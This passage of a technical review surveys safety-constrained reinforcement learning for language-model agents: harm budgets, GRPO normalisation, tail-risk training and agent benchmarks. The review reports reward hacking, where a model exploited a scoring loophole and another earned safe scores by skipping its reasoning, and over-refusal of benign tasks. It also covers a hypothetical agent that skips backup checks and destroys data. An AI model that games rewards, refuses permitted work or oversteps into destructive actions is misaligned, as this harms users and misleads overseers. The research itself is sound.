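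| Scores | Multipliers | Harm | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| p^0.3 | Both at the cap of 10 | 7.1% | 5.0% |
| Unmodified | Settled | 7.5% | 3.0% |
| Calibrated | Harm settled, refusal at 0 | 5.8% | 4.0% |
| p^3 | Both at 0 | 12.2% | 3.0% |

With the unmodified scores, Han also compared the budget with fixed penalties. Under the budget, the harm multiplier peaked at about 2 and settled at 1.42. A fixed weight of 2 gave about the same harm as the budget (8.1% against 7.6%), but a fixed weight of 1.42 gave 12.0%, barely better than no penalty. Reusing the final multiplier as a fixed weight therefore doesn't reproduce the budget's result.

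Calibration would have to be far more accurate for rare harms. A remaining bias of 0.01 is tolerable with a 10% budget, but it is 100 times a budget of 1 in 10,000. Two hundred labelled episodes would probably contain no data losses, so they couldn't show whether the scorer misses them.

### One violation in a group

Standardising the cost separately keeps λ but loses the severity of a harm. This follows from the formulas, and the experiments above didn't test it. Suppose one attempt in a group of G has a cost of 1 and the rest have a cost of 0. The mean is 1/G. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, give the standard deviation of k ones among G attempts as √(k(G − k))/G, which is √(G − 1)/G for a single one. The standardised cost of the violation is then

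(1 − 1/G) / (√(G − 1)/G) = √(G − 1)

For G = 8, the standardised penalty is 2.65. If the raw penalty for the violation is 1,000 instead of 1, the numerator and the denominator both grow a thousandfold and the result is still 2.65, so deleting a log file and deleting a production database get the same standardised penalty. *Beyond Variance* (2026) contains a similar result for wrong answers, where the penalty's size cancels out of the standardised advantage because the standard deviation grows by the same factor.

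When two violations fall in the same group, their severity does affect the standardised costs, but a severe violation can mask a mild one. If one attempt costs 1,000, another costs 1 and the other six cost 0, the standardised costs are 2.65, −0.375 and −0.378, so the mild violation is treated almost exactly like the clean attempts. Severity can also affect the multiplier λ, because the dual update uses the average raw cost. One severe violation would then raise λ and increase the penalty for violations in later batches, including trivial ones.

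Separate standardising also doesn't help groups in which all attempts have the same cost. Bay and Yearick put the probability of such a silent group at

p^G + (1 − p)^G

where p is the chance that a single attempt gets a 1. On a large set of mathematics problems, 44% of groups of eight were silent about correctness. For the improved storage agent, which destroys data in 1 of 10,000 episodes, 99.92% of groups of eight would be silent about data loss. The same happens at the other extreme. If all eight attempts delete the same mislabelled disk, the cost term is zero, however high λ is.

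Han avoided silent groups by selecting prompts. He kept only the 130 of 598 candidates for which four responses from the base model included at least one harmful and at least one harmless response. The same rule would keep about 1 in 2,500 of the storage agent's ordinary tasks, so engineers would have to build dangerous scenarios instead.

### Unscaled advantages and other remedies

A simple alternative is to subtract the group mean and skip the division, as a variant called Dr. GRPO does. A lone violation with cost s then lowers the advantage by λs(1 − 1/G), which still depends on both the multiplier and the severity. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (Lamb, Golinski and colleagues, 2026) proves that this version preserves the direction of the Lagrangian's gradient on average, before clipping, which standardising does not. The division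 can also harm training on long tasks. In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026), which studies agents that rarely succeed, the division alone determined whether training was catastrophic or benign.

However, *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calculates that dropping the division shrinks advantages nearly threefold in groups of eight and up to tenfold in groups of 64 to 128. Rare violations also count for less, unless λ or the severity grades make up the difference. By Bay and Yearick's formulas, a group of eight with one violation produces an update 66% as large as an evenly split group under standard GRPO, but only 44% as large without the division. This may help explain why, without a budget, Han's unscaled model was more harmful than standard GRPO (13.1% against 8.9%).

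The rest of the update may also weaken the effect of severity. Because of the clip, an advantage 1,000 times larger doesn't produce a change 1,000 times larger. Groups whose samples all receive the same reward still give no learning signal, because, as *Where Groups Split* (2026) proves, their advantages are zero with or without the division.

Lamb and colleagues used unscaled advantages to train language-model agents to complete tasks within limits on tokens, tool calls or steps. One of their reward schemes combines a learned penalty for exceeding the limit at all with a separate severity penalty that grows with the excess. If every attempt in a group exceeds its limit, the learned penalty cancels, but the severity penalty can still rank the attempts. Of eleven objectives, this scheme came closest on average to the best result at each limit, while a fixed score of −1 for any attempt that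 exceeded the limit generally produced the best compliance.

The learned multiplier is capped so that a success over the token limit never scores below a failure within it. That order makes sense for tokens, but it should be reversed for data loss, since an agent that leaves a project untidy has done better than one that tidies it and destroys a database. Agents also exceed the token limit often enough that many groups contain runs both over and within it, whereas data loss is too rare to divide many groups in this way.

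Rownak, Bhatti and Ahmed (2026), in *Ranking-Augmented On-Policy Optimization with Adaptive Advantage-Normalization for Constrained Control*, kept the division but subtracted a severity penalty afterwards, so that the division couldn't cancel it. The task was to manage a hybrid vehicle's engine for 3,605 steps and finish with the battery charge within a narrow band. As with many agent harms, a violation appears only at the end of a long episode. Late in training, 75.4% of episodes met the constraint, compared with 27.4% for PPO-Lagrangian, but the target was 99%. The constraint weights were saturated, at or near their caps, for most of training, and raising the cap on the severity weight made the results worse.

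Silent groups need a reference point outside the group. Salmani-Zarchi, Rahimi and colleagues (2026), in *MDP-GRPO*, trained models to follow several formatting rules at once and compared each response partly with a fixed standard of meeting half the rules, so a group in which every response fails still gets a negative signal. On their own test set, the share of prompts with every rule met rose from 29.0% to 32.6% for one model and from 24.8% to 24.9% for another. For the storage agent, a fixed standard would penalise a group in which all eight attempts destroy data. But nearly all groups lose no data, and these would get a uniform positive signal that also reinforces any skipped backup checks.

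None of these changes identifies which action caused the harm. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), which studies agents that care for people with dementia, notes that standardising scores separately gives a safety score with little variation a strong influence on training, and that summing scores across turns before standardising hides which turn went wrong.

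## Experiments with tail-risk training and distributional critics in language models

Lagrange multipliers limit average harm. Other researchers have trained language models directly on their worst outcomes, or have still optimized average return but given PPO a critic that predicts the whole distribution of returns.

### Training on the worst episodes

Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, adapted Greenberg and colleagues' gradual schedule to language models that continue a given text. In one task, the model read up to 64 tokens of a film review and wrote up to 48 more, and a sentiment classifier scored the result. In two others, it continued Wikipedia discussion comments or text from the web, and a toxicity classifier scored the result. Most experiments used GPT-2, with 117 million parameters, and one used GPT-J, with 6 billion.

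Each training iteration had four steps:

1. Draw 128 prompts and write one continuation for each.
2. Score the continuations and rank all 128 episodes.
3. Keep the episodes with the lowest returns and discard the rest.
4. Run an ordinary PPO update, with its critic and KL penalty, on the episodes that remain.

The method discards nothing for the first 30 iterations. The share kept then falls steadily to α (40% for reviews and 20% for comments), which it reaches 95% of the way through training. The review task ran for 194 iterations, so the model trained at its target risk level for only about the last ten. The slow start, together with a starting model fine-tuned on positive text, is meant to prevent blindness to success.

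The table compares ordinary training (first number) with risk-averse training (second number). The tail score is the average score on the lowest-scoring test prompts. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a fixed set of positive or non-toxic texts written by people, so lower is better.

| Task | Model | Tail score | Average score | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | GPT-2 | −1.16 → −0.44 | – | 44.3 → 47.4 |
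| Film reviews | GPT-J | −1.51 → −1.11 | 1.01 → 1.24 | 22.1 → 23.0 |
| Web text | GPT-2 | 2.44 → 2.83 | 4.29 → 4.58 | 147.3 → 155.2 |
| Wikipedia comments | GPT-2 | 1.69 → 2.06 | – | – |

The risk-averse model also led across the whole range of prompts, by the widest margin on the most negative ones. The gain on comments is clear, but the gain on reviews is less certain because the GPT-2 scores varied so much between three training runs (standard deviations of 0.37 and 0.51). The GPT-J result comes from one run on 70% of the data, with batches of eight and a GPT-2 model as the KL reference.

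The average also improved, which is odd because an objective aimed at the worst cases shouldn't beat average-reward training on the average if both ran to completion under the same KL penalty. The higher perplexity suggests that the risk-averse model moved further from its starting point, so ordinary training with a weaker KL penalty might have improved the average as much. Consistent with this, lowering α from 40% to 20% raised the average review score from 1.57 to 1.76 and perplexity from 46.3 to 48.6.

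Perplexity also doesn't capture all of the damage. After a reviewer called a film awful and its plot stupid, the risk-averse model continued that the acting "was fantastic and I loved", and the classifier rewarded the switch to praise.

The update differs from the CVaR gradient of Tamar and colleagues, which only makes bad episodes less likely. PPO compares each remaining episode with the critic's prediction, so it makes the better ones more likely. In effect, this is average-reward training concentrated mostly on low-scoring prompts.

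### Hard prompts and unlucky responses

Most of those prompts scored low before the model wrote anything. Of the review openings in the test set that scored below −2.8, 1,806 came from negative reviews and 16 from positive ones. With one continuation per prompt, the ranking can't distinguish a hard prompt from an unlucky response to an easy one.

The difference matters a lot for agents. Suppose a reckless storage agent never looks for a backup. On every project, it succeeds in 98% of attempts and destroys data in 2%. A cautious agent always succeeds on 95% of projects and always gives up harmlessly on the other 5%, where the disks have no readable labels. As before, a success returns 1, a harmless failure 0 and a data loss −5.

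| Average return over the worst 5% of | Reckless agent | Cautious agent |
|---|---|---|
| Projects, ranked by their average return | 0.88 | 0 |
| Attempts at each project, then averaged over projects | −1.4 | 0.95 |
| All episodes pooled together | −1.4 | 0 |

A tail over prompts (first row) favours the reckless agent, whose shortcut usually works, because averaging over each project hides its occasional losses. Those losses show up when the tail is taken over responses to one prompt (second row).

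Chaudhary and colleagues rank all episodes together, as in the third row. This exposes the reckless agent only if a data loss scores worse than the results of hard projects. If the hopeless 5% of projects each returned −6 because of a large cloud bill, they would fill the tail and the data losses would fall outside it.

Repeated attempts at a task reveal the role of luck only if the luck varies between attempts. If every attempt starts from an exact copy of a project that has a backup, an agent that skips the check never loses data permanently, but if the project has no backup, it might lose data nearly every time. The effect of the agent's recklessness then appears as a difference between projects that look the same to it. To include these losses in the tail of the distribution over responses, engineers would have to vary hidden facts, such as whether a backup exists, between attempts.

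### One model with an adjustable risk level

The risk-conditioned method of Liu and colleagues computes the CVaR over the responses to each prompt, then averages it over prompts. In training, the model writes 32 responses to each of eight prompts, and each prompt comes with a risk level α drawn from 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. A tiny network turns α into proportions for mixing five small sets of weight adjustments, so an operator can choose α when using the model, without retraining. On Pythia-70M, a model with 70 million parameters, this added about 1% to the parameters and 8% to the training time.

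The main safety test used harmful questions from the Safe RLHF project and scored the responses with one of the project's cost models. For each question, Liu and colleagues drew 64 responses and averaged the scores of the worst 20%, 40%, 60% or 80%. The table gives these averages for Pythia-70M, with the sign of the cost reversed so that higher is safer. The two fixed models were trained with Chaudhary and colleagues' method.

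| Model | Worst 20% | Worst 40% | Worst 60% | Worst 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before risk training | −2.83 | −2.66 | −2.60 | −2.38 |
| Fixed, trained at α = 0.9 | 5.57 | 6.62 | 7.55 | 8.74 |
| Fixed, trained at α = 0.1 | 8.48 | 8.68 | 9.06 | 9.14 |
| Adjustable, α set to match the column | 8.54 | 8.71 | 9.08 | 9.19 |

Training on a narrow tail helped on the worst 20% of responses, where the model trained at α = 0.1 beat the one trained at α = 0.9 by almost three points. The adjustable model's α also worked as intended. Raising it from 0.16 to 0.46 lowered the model's score on the worst 20% from 8.55 to 6.12.

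But the adjustable model never beat the fixed α = 0.1 model by more than 0.06, well within the variation between runs. An operator who cares only about harm might as well leave the control at its strictest setting. The reason to relax it would be to get more helpful answers, but the experiments don't measure helpfulness. Classifiers scored sentiment, toxicity or harm, and an additional AI judge rated only safety. The training reward for harmful questions also had no helpfulness term, so only the KL penalty discouraged blanket refusal. Relaxing α did help on film reviews, where the adjustable model scored 0.90 on the worst 80% and the fixed α = 0.1 model scored 0.79.

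One example suggests that a relaxed setting can make an answer less safe without making it more useful. Asked how to poison a boss, the adjustable version of a larger Pythia model refused at α = 0.2 and recommended talking to the boss. At α = 0.8 it also refused, but added that lethal poisons should be made under professional supervision.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that calibrating α remains an unsolved problem and that someone could deliberately turn up the control to make a model less careful. They recommend limiting users to a tested range in high-stakes settings and logging their choices.

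They also ran the safety test on Pythia-2.8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but these results add little confirmation. For the untrained model, the model given a risk level only in its prompt, and the five fixed models, all 28 scores are exactly 0.05 higher on Pythia-2.8B than on Pythia-70M, and 0.11 to 0.13 higher on Llama. Separate training runs on such different models would be very unlikely to produce nearly constant differences. Whatever the cause, someone would need to repeat the larger experiments before they could count as evidence that the method scales.

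Taking the tail over responses also doesn't solve the problem of rare harm. For a yes-or-no cost, each prompt's CVaR is again its harm rate divided by α as long as that rate is below α, so averaging over prompts gives the average harm rate divided by α.

The other difficulty is sampling rare losses. If the storage agent destroys data in 1 of 10,000 attempts, a set of 32 attempts contains a loss about 0.3% of the time. GRPO already draws several attempts per prompt, so a tail objective over responses is a natural addition, but 5% of a group of eight is less than one response. For tasks that take ten hours, even 32 attempts per prompt would require a lot of compute.

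### Constraining every level of cost

*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* avoids the choice of α. Its method, RAD, requires the trained model's costs to compare well with a reference model's across the whole distribution, a condition called stochastic dominance. In the simplest version, first-order dominance, the condition is

P(C > h) ≤ P(C_ref > h) for every cost level h

where C is the trained model's cost and C_ref the reference model's. If this holds, CVaR is no higher than the reference's at any α. It also rules out safety compensation, because very safe responses can't make up for a larger share of responses above a harmful level.

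First-order dominance can be too strict. Suppose the reference agent loses 1,000 files in 1% of episodes and a new agent loses 10 files in 2%. The new agent loses 0.2 files per episode on average, against 10 for the reference, but it fails the condition because it loses files more often.

When the cost is binary, the condition only requires that the agent cause harm no more often than the reference policy. For a storage agent that might destroy data, this is an ordinary expected-cost budget with d set to the reference's rate of data loss. If the reference were the fast policy, the agent could destroy data in up to 2% of episodes.

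### Critics that predict a distribution

*DVPO* (Zhu, Xi and colleagues, 2025) gives PPO a distributional critic. At each token, three sets of outputs each predict 200 quantiles of the remaining return, and the method averages them. The critic's loss adds seven terms to quantile regression. One matches the average of the lowest predictions to its target, and another does the same for the highest. A third penalizes the critic when the lower tail is more spread out than its target or the upper tail is less spread out.

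Zhu and colleagues designed their critic to tolerate incorrect rewards, which has little to do with preventing harm. It suppresses unusually low values as noise and keeps high values to encourage exploration. For an agent, though, an isolated low return may come from the one batch in ten where it lost data, and a critic designed to shrink its lower tail could remove the evidence of that loss, which is the signal that matters most.

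DVPO's policy update doesn't use the shape of the distribution. DVPO computes an advantage for each quantile and then takes the mean. Since the calculation uses only addition, subtraction and multiplication by constants, the result equals the ordinary advantage computed from the critic's mean predictions. Any gain therefore has to come from better estimates of the mean.

The tests used Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, on multi-turn dialogue, mathematics and science, and none measured harm. The rewards were deliberately imperfect. In mathematics and science, for example, each training label was the majority vote among five of the model's own answers. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over five dialogue domains or over seven mathematics and science benchmarks.

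| Method | Critic | Dialogue | Trained on science | Trained on mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | – | 86.3 | 34.6 | 34.6 |
| GRPO | None | 28.8 | 35.8 | 35.3 |
| REINFORCE++ | None | 83.9 | 37.7 | 36.7 |
| PPO | Predicts the mean | 85.2 | 37.3 | 34.7 |
| DVPO | Predicts quantiles | 86.8 | 39.6 | 39.7 |

DVPO had the best average in every column, though in dialogue it was only half a point above the model with no reinforcement learning.

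To find out what produced the gain, Zhu and colleagues varied the strength of the risk control in the science experiment. With it switched off, accuracy was 36.4%, below PPO's 37.3%, so the richer critic alone didn't help. At settings of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2, accuracy was 37.0%, 39.6% and 37.4%. The gain thus depended on the risk terms, but it was clear only at 0.1.

More than 80% of the improvement from 36.4% to 39.6% came from two small sets of competition problems, one of which has 30 questions. The score also peaks at the chosen number of quantiles, with 38.4% at 100, 39.6% at 200 and 37.6% at 500. Such a narrow peak on small tests could easily be partly due to chance.

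*DFPO* (Zhu, Xi and colleagues, 2026) replaces the separate quantiles with a generative critic, to get a more detailed distribution than independently learned quantiles provide. The critic starts from random numbers and moves each one in small steps, in directions computed from the model's internal state, until together they form a sample of possible returns. A consistency term keeps the paths from tangling, and a risk term again matches the averages of the lowest and highest predictions to their targets.

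The tasks were again dialogue, mathematics and science with noisy rewards, and DFPO outperformed PPO, GRPO and FlowRL, another method based on generative flows. These results add evidence about noisy rewards but not about harm.

These critics would also have trouble representing rare harm. DVPO's lowest quantile is 0.5%, which is 50 times the rate of an agent that destroys data in 1 of 10,000 episodes. Categorical critics, an older design, divide the range of returns into fixed bins and predict a probability for each. With enough losses in the training data, they could in principle assign a bin a probability of 0.01%.

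### Is a critic worth adding?

Under noisy rewards, an ordinary critic gave no consistent advantage. GRPO, which trains without a critic, fell from 86.3% to 28.8% in dialogue, but REINFORCE++ also trains without one and stayed at 83.9%. REINFORCE++ also beat PPO, which uses a critic, on both science and mathematics. These results are therefore a weak reason for GRPO users to take on a critic's extra memory and computation.

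Rare harm is a better reason to use a critic, though these experiments don't test it. A cost critic that had learned from data losses in earlier batches could penalise a skipped backup check even in a group of attempts where none destroys data. It would only need to predict the mean cost. A distributional critic would add something only if the policy update also used the shape of the distribution, and DVPO's update doesn't.

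## Experiments with agents that act over many steps

Few researchers have published results from training a language-model agent under a budget on harm. The clearest test is *GPAgentBench-2K*, whose agent conducts medical consultations. Two robotics projects apply the same idea to robots that follow written instructions. There are few tests on agents that browse the web, write code or administer computer systems, and few that train a multi-turn agent on its worst outcomes. Most agent-safety training instead uses fixed reward weights or comparisons between episodes.

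### A clinical agent with a budget of zero

In *GPAgentBench-2K*, the agent plays a general practitioner. It has at most ten turns, and in each it can ask a question, examine the patient, order a test, make a diagnosis, treat or refer. An action mask allows treatment only after a diagnosis, and the episode normally ends with a treatment or a referral. The benchmark contains 2,428 cases from real visits, all checked by two senior physicians. GPT-4o-mini plays the patient, who may be impatient, forgetful or confused.

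The agent earns up to 5 points for a correct diagnosis and 3 for a correct treatment. The safety cost is 1 if the agent treats a patient who needs a specialist or refers one whom a general practitioner could have treated, and 0 otherwise. The benchmark reports missed and needless referrals separately, but training combines them into this cost. A second cost measures the price of the tests ordered.

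The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, with ordinary GRPO and with Constrained GRPO, which standardises reward and cost separately.

| Measure | Untrained | GRPO | Constrained GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed referrals (201 patients) | 89.6% | 83.6% | 82.1% |
| Needless referrals (284 patients) | 21.1% | 28.5% | 26.1% |
| Correct diagnoses | 40.4% | 48.5% | 52.2% |
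| Correct choice to treat or refer | 47.4% | 48.7% | 51.0% |
| Cost of tests per consultation | $445 | $438 | $435 |

Constrained GRPO missed referrals for 3 fewer of the 201 patients than GRPO did, a difference of 1.5 percentage points. The standard error is 2.2 points for the untrained model, and the same calculation gives about 2.7 for the trained ones, so the difference could easily be chance. These standard errors reflect only the choice of test patients, and a second training run might differ by more.

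The experiment is a weak test of a budget because the budget for wrong endings was zero. Their average can't fall below zero, so the multiplier could only rise, and the researchers capped it at 6 to keep training stable, which makes it a fixed penalty once it reaches the cap. The agent also had a budget of $100 per consultation for tests but spent $435, so it met neither limit.

The combined cost also doesn't distinguish missed referrals from unnecessary ones. An agent that treated everyone would make the right choice for 284 of the 485 test patients, or 58.6%, compared with the trained agent's 51.0%. If the two error rates were calculated as defined, the trained agent referred 17.9% of the patients who needed a specialist and 26.1% of those who didn't. The reward doesn't correct this, because a correct referral earns no points for diagnosis or treatment. Separate budgets for the two errors,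 like the ones Han set for harmful answers and needless refusals, would at least let a designer treat a missed cancer as worse than an unnecessary appointment.

Rare harm can't explain the poor result, since 41% of the test patients needed a referral and the untrained agent missed nine in ten of them. Harm this common creates the opposite problem for GRPO, because many groups of attempts would contain no referral to learn from. With eight attempts per group at the starting miss rate, this would be true of about 42% of the groups for patients who need a referral. The share would be higher if the misses clustered in particular patients.

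Larger models did better without any of this training, but they erred in different ways. Claude Opus 4.7 had the most accurate diagnoses (70.0%) but missed 67.2% of required referrals. Kimi K2.6 missed only 40.3%, but it needlessly referred 71.8% of the patients it should have treated. A limit on missed referrals alone would favour Kimi K2.6, though a clinic that used it would send most of its routine patients to specialists.

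### Robots that follow written instructions

Vision-language-action models take camera images and a written instruction and produce robot movements. Their episodes are longer than a consultation, but each step is only a small movement. In *SafeVLA*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained such a model by formulating its task as a constrained Markov decision process.

On tasks where a robot moves around and handles objects, *SafeVLA* reports an 83.58% reduction in the cost of safety violations and a 3.85% gain in task performance. Zhang and colleagues also report that the learned behaviour reduced rare, extreme failures and carried over to unfamiliar conditions.

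*SafeDojo* retested the method on a robot arm that has to avoid obstacles, and compared it with a new one. The new method trains the arm inside a video model that predicts what the camera would see after each movement, so collisions during this training happen only in the model's predictions. The new method still needs examples of collisions. For each group of four tasks, the researchers trained the video model and a predictor of obstacle contact on 750 simulated episodes with a collision and 750 without.

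The predictor gives each step a probability of contact, and an episode's cost is the average over its 16 riskiest steps. This resembles a CVaR taken over the steps of one episode, and it keeps hundreds of harmless steps from diluting a few dangerous ones. However, an episode with three steps of certain contact and no other risk costs 3/16, or 0.19, which is within the budget of 0.2. Under the same formula, a storage agent could delete a production database once per episode at a cost of 0.06.

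The table gives success rates in simulation, where an episode lasts about 270 steps. A safe success means the arm finished the task without touching an obstacle. All methods were trained only on layouts with obstacles near the target, and the new layouts place obstacles farther from the target, along the arm's path.

| Method | Task success, trained layouts | Safe success, trained layouts | Task success, new layouts | Safe success, new layouts |
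|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 52.12% | 39.00% | 52.12% | 43.38% |
| PPO on reward alone | 54.12% | 39.88% | 52.12% | 43.25% |
| Filter that corrects unsafe movements | 32.38% | 28.50% | 33.13% | 30.50% |
| SafeVLA | 54.25% | 45.00% | 56.50% | 49.50% |
| SafeDojo | 64.50% | 53.25% | 57.00% | 49.62% |

Both constrained methods improved safety without reducing task success, and they kept their gains over the starting model on new layouts. SafeDojo's advantage over SafeVLA shrank from 8.25 points on trained layouts to 0.12 on new ones, or about one episode in 800. In at least 11% of SafeDojo's episodes on trained layouts, the agent finished the task but touched an obstacle on the way.

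The predicted cost at the end of training was 0.101, about half the budget. *SafeDojo* cautions that this doesn't show the constraint holds in deployment, because the cost comes from a learned predictor inside a learned simulation.

The multiplier also had little time to adapt, because training made only 20 to 100 policy updates and each one changed the multiplier by 0.05 times the excess cost. The starting value therefore worked much like a hand-picked penalty weight. On one task, safe success was 38% with a starting value of 0.1, 58% with 0.2 and 26% with 0.6. On the same task, a fixed weight gave 46% safe success and 68% task success, compared with 48% and 60% for the adaptive weight.

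Task success fell when the researchers removed the arm's safety constraint, because collisions blocked the arm, loosened its grip or knocked the target away. The storage agent gains from its risky shortcut in 99 of 100 cases, so a constraint would probably be worse for its performance than for the arm's.

*ShieldVLA* (2026) argues that Lagrangian training of these models often leaves some violations or makes them too cautious. It trains a critic to estimate which states the robot can still keep safe. The policy pursues the reward in those states and concentrates on recovery near unsafe ones. A vision-language model scores the images for safety against a written rubric, so nobody has to label costs by hand. Across five benchmarks, cumulative cost was 57% lower on average than with SafeVLA, and the task success rate was 0.13 higher. Like other recovery methods, it depends on the critic to detect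 danger, which is plainer in images of a robot near a vase than in a disk label.

### A search agent with fixed penalties

In *SafeSearch*, Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues (2026) studied language models that search a copy of Wikipedia up to three times before answering. Access to search made models more likely to give harmful answers. For example, a model might look up kidnapping cases to explain the legal consequences, then repeat the operational details it found. On one set of harmful prompts, Qwen2.5-7B gave harmful answers 16.2% of the time without search, 29.1% with it, and 32.4% after reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers.

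The proposed remedy is to train the agent with PPO on a mix of ordinary questions and harmful prompts. An AI judge scores each final answer to a harmful prompt. An unsafe answer gets −1.5, and a safe one gets 1 to 4 points for helpfulness, so the agent gets a higher reward for offering a safe alternative than for refusing flatly. The judge also gives each search query +1 if it is safe and −3.5 if it is unsafe, scaled down by a small weight. Scoring queries addresses credit assignment directly, because the penalty applies to the query where the problem began.

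| Training | Harmful answers | Helpfulness of safe answers (1–4) | Episodes with a search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 32.4% | 2.55 | 72.8% |
| Full method | 6.7% | 2.76 | 21.8% |
| Without the query score | 10.2% | 2.59 | 41.9% |
| Without the query and helpfulness scores | 4.8% | 2.04 | 15.3% |

All figures in the table are for the same harmful prompts. The full method kept accuracy on ordinary questions the same or raised it slightly. Blocking unsafe queries without retraining the model barely helped (30.5% harmful answers), which suggests that the model also needed training on its answers.

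A budget would have made the choice between these versions explicit. Only the last version meets a 5% limit on this set, and its safe answers are clearly less helpful. With a 10% limit, the full method also complies and is the better choice. Zhan and colleagues used fixed weights instead, and the resulting rate of 6.7% was not a target they had set. They also did not need methods for rare harms, because a third of the prompts already produced a harmful answer.

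### Rubric scores for tool use

*RUBAS* (Loye, Su and colleagues, 2026) scores an agent's episode with a checklist instead of a single judgement. For each of 2,353 training tasks, GPT-5.1 wrote yes-or-no criteria in up to four categories: choice of tools, inputs to the tools, safety of the final response, and helpfulness. A criterion might require the agent to call a particular search tool before it acts. Programs check all the criteria except refusals, which an AI judge assesses. The reward is a weighted average of the four scores, and GRPO trains the agent on eight attempts per task, each with at most four turns.

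With the checklist, Qwen3-8B's average risk score over four agent-safety benchmarks fell from 52.7% to 15.9%, while its score for ordinary tool use fell from 83.7 to 79.5. A simpler reward for refusing harmful tasks and using safe tools on others reached 24.2% and 80.8, so the checklist lowered risk by a further 8.3 percentage points and the tool-use score by a further 1.3 points.

We learn more about budgets from the failures. On another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, training with a safety classifier as the reward gave an average risk of 20.7% and direct preference optimisation gave 6.9%, both lower than the checklist's 28.2%. But the models trained with the classifier and with preference optimisation failed in the same way as the storage agent that never deletes anything. They scored 0.0 on ordinary tool use in all three training runs, because they repeated text or stopped issuing tool calls.

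Both broken models would have satisfied a limit on risk alone. A second constraint requiring a minimum level of ordinary tool use would at least have ruled them out, although a constraint can't guarantee that training finds a better model. Loye and colleagues relied on the helpfulness category and on weights that they tuned in separate experiments. They also had to penalize empty reasoning to keep the model from getting a safe score by skipping its reasoning.

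### Judging whole episodes in pairs

Some harms are hard to score but easy to compare. For example, an agent that refuses at once and one that follows a malicious instruction for several steps before giving up may both end without finishing the task. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues, 2026) uses an AI judge that compares two complete episodes and picks the safer and more appropriate one. The agent attempts each task four times, and each attempt's safety reward is the number of other attempts it beats, plus half a point for each tie. The agent also gets smaller rewards for correct formatting and short responses. It can write out a safety check before it acts, and it has a refusal tool that ends the episode.

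The results depended on how cautious each model was to begin with. The harm score (0 to 1) comes from malicious tasks, and the refusal rate comes from matching benign tasks.

| Model | Harm score, before and after | Benign tasks refused, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.18 → 0.09 | 13% → 15% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 0.09 → 0.08 | 13% → 23% |
| Phi-4 | 0.06 → 0.09 | 43% → 19% |

Phi-4 stopped refusing more than half of the benign tasks it had previously refused, but became more harmful. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm is tolerable, which a harm budget would have set in advance. Pairwise judging can't supply that limit by itself. If all four attempts destroy data, one can still win its three comparisons and get the top reward, and if all four are safe, one may still come last. The judge would also have to label episodes as acceptable or not, much as Dai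 and colleagues added safety labels to their rankings. For rare harms, pairwise judging has the same gap as GRPO.

### Does safety training survive more training?

An agent that meets its budget may go through further training to make it more useful. Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, tested the effects of this training. Most of the 144 tasks are legitimate requests with a hidden risk, such as freeing as much space as possible on a nearly full disk. One language model simulates the tools, and another scores each episode from 0 to 3 for safety and, separately, for helpfulness.

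All 19 open-weight models that Plaut tested scored poorly on safety. They typically acted at the first opportunity instead of gathering information. Plaut then used direct preference optimisation to train four of them on safety, on helpfulness, on both in sequence, or on the average of the two scores.

Models trained for safety and then for helpfulness kept 84% of the safety advantage that safety training had given them over models trained only for helpfulness. Plaut suggests that safe behaviour may already be close to a good solution for helpfulness. The helpfulness stage also penalised distance from the safety-trained model, which may have helped preserve the advantage. A developer who starts from that model but lets training move further from it could lose more of the advantage.

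Across all training configurations, higher safety scores tended to come with lower helpfulness scores, roughly along a single line (R² = 0.77). Training on the average of the two scores only produced another point on that line. Yet the training data included episodes that scored well on both, in which the agent gathered information and then offered the user a choice of actions.

Setting a budget could have selected a point on this line. A fixed weight does that badly when the trade-off is a straight line, as the storage agent's mixture of fast and careful policies showed. But neither would have moved the models above the line, and Plaut's results suggest that finding those better policies is harder than choosing a point on the line. The models were preference-trained on 72 tasks, so reinforcement learning with more exploration might do better.

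### Rules written from one-bit warnings

*Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (Gallego, 2026) describes a method in which a model writes rules for itself while its weights stay fixed. The model attempts a task a few times and receives the reward, along with a warning if a step was dangerous but no explanation of why. It then reviews the attempts, guesses what caused the warnings and rewrites a list of instructions that it will read in the next round.

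Gallego tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash in five small grid worlds and five written scenarios, such as a database migration. In one grid, pushing a box into a corner is irreversible and carries a hidden penalty. The model identified entering certain cells from the north as dangerous and took a longer route. It usually found safe behaviour within one or two rounds (5 to 15 episodes). One warning per episode eventually worked as well as one per step, though it sometimes took an extra round.

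The warnings were essential. A model that reflected on reward alone got worse in a boat-racing grid. It started with a safe route, but its reflections led it to exploit a loophole in the score.

This method handles sparse signals differently. One warning can produce a rule that applies to every later episode, whereas a single penalty in a GRPO batch only slightly changes some probabilities. If the storage agent destroys a database, a note to check for backups could take effect in the next episode. But the agent must still cause the harm or come close to it once. At 1 loss in 10,000 episodes, the first warning would take 10,000 episodes on average. The model can also ignore its written rules, and the method doesn't control the rate of harm, although Gallego describes the goal as maximum reward with no expected warnings.

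False alarms did less damage than they would to a method that uses a Lagrange multiplier. When half of all safe steps triggered a false warning, the hidden safety score fell by 15% on average, but by 59% in the grid that tests whether the agent behaves when its supervisor is absent. The models coped by looking for patterns, for instance by treating an action as dangerous only if it drew warnings in at least two episodes. That filter works when real dangers recur, but an agent that applied it to rare harms would dismiss a single real data loss as noise. Gallego didn't test monitors that miss real harms.

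### Authorised work that looks dangerous

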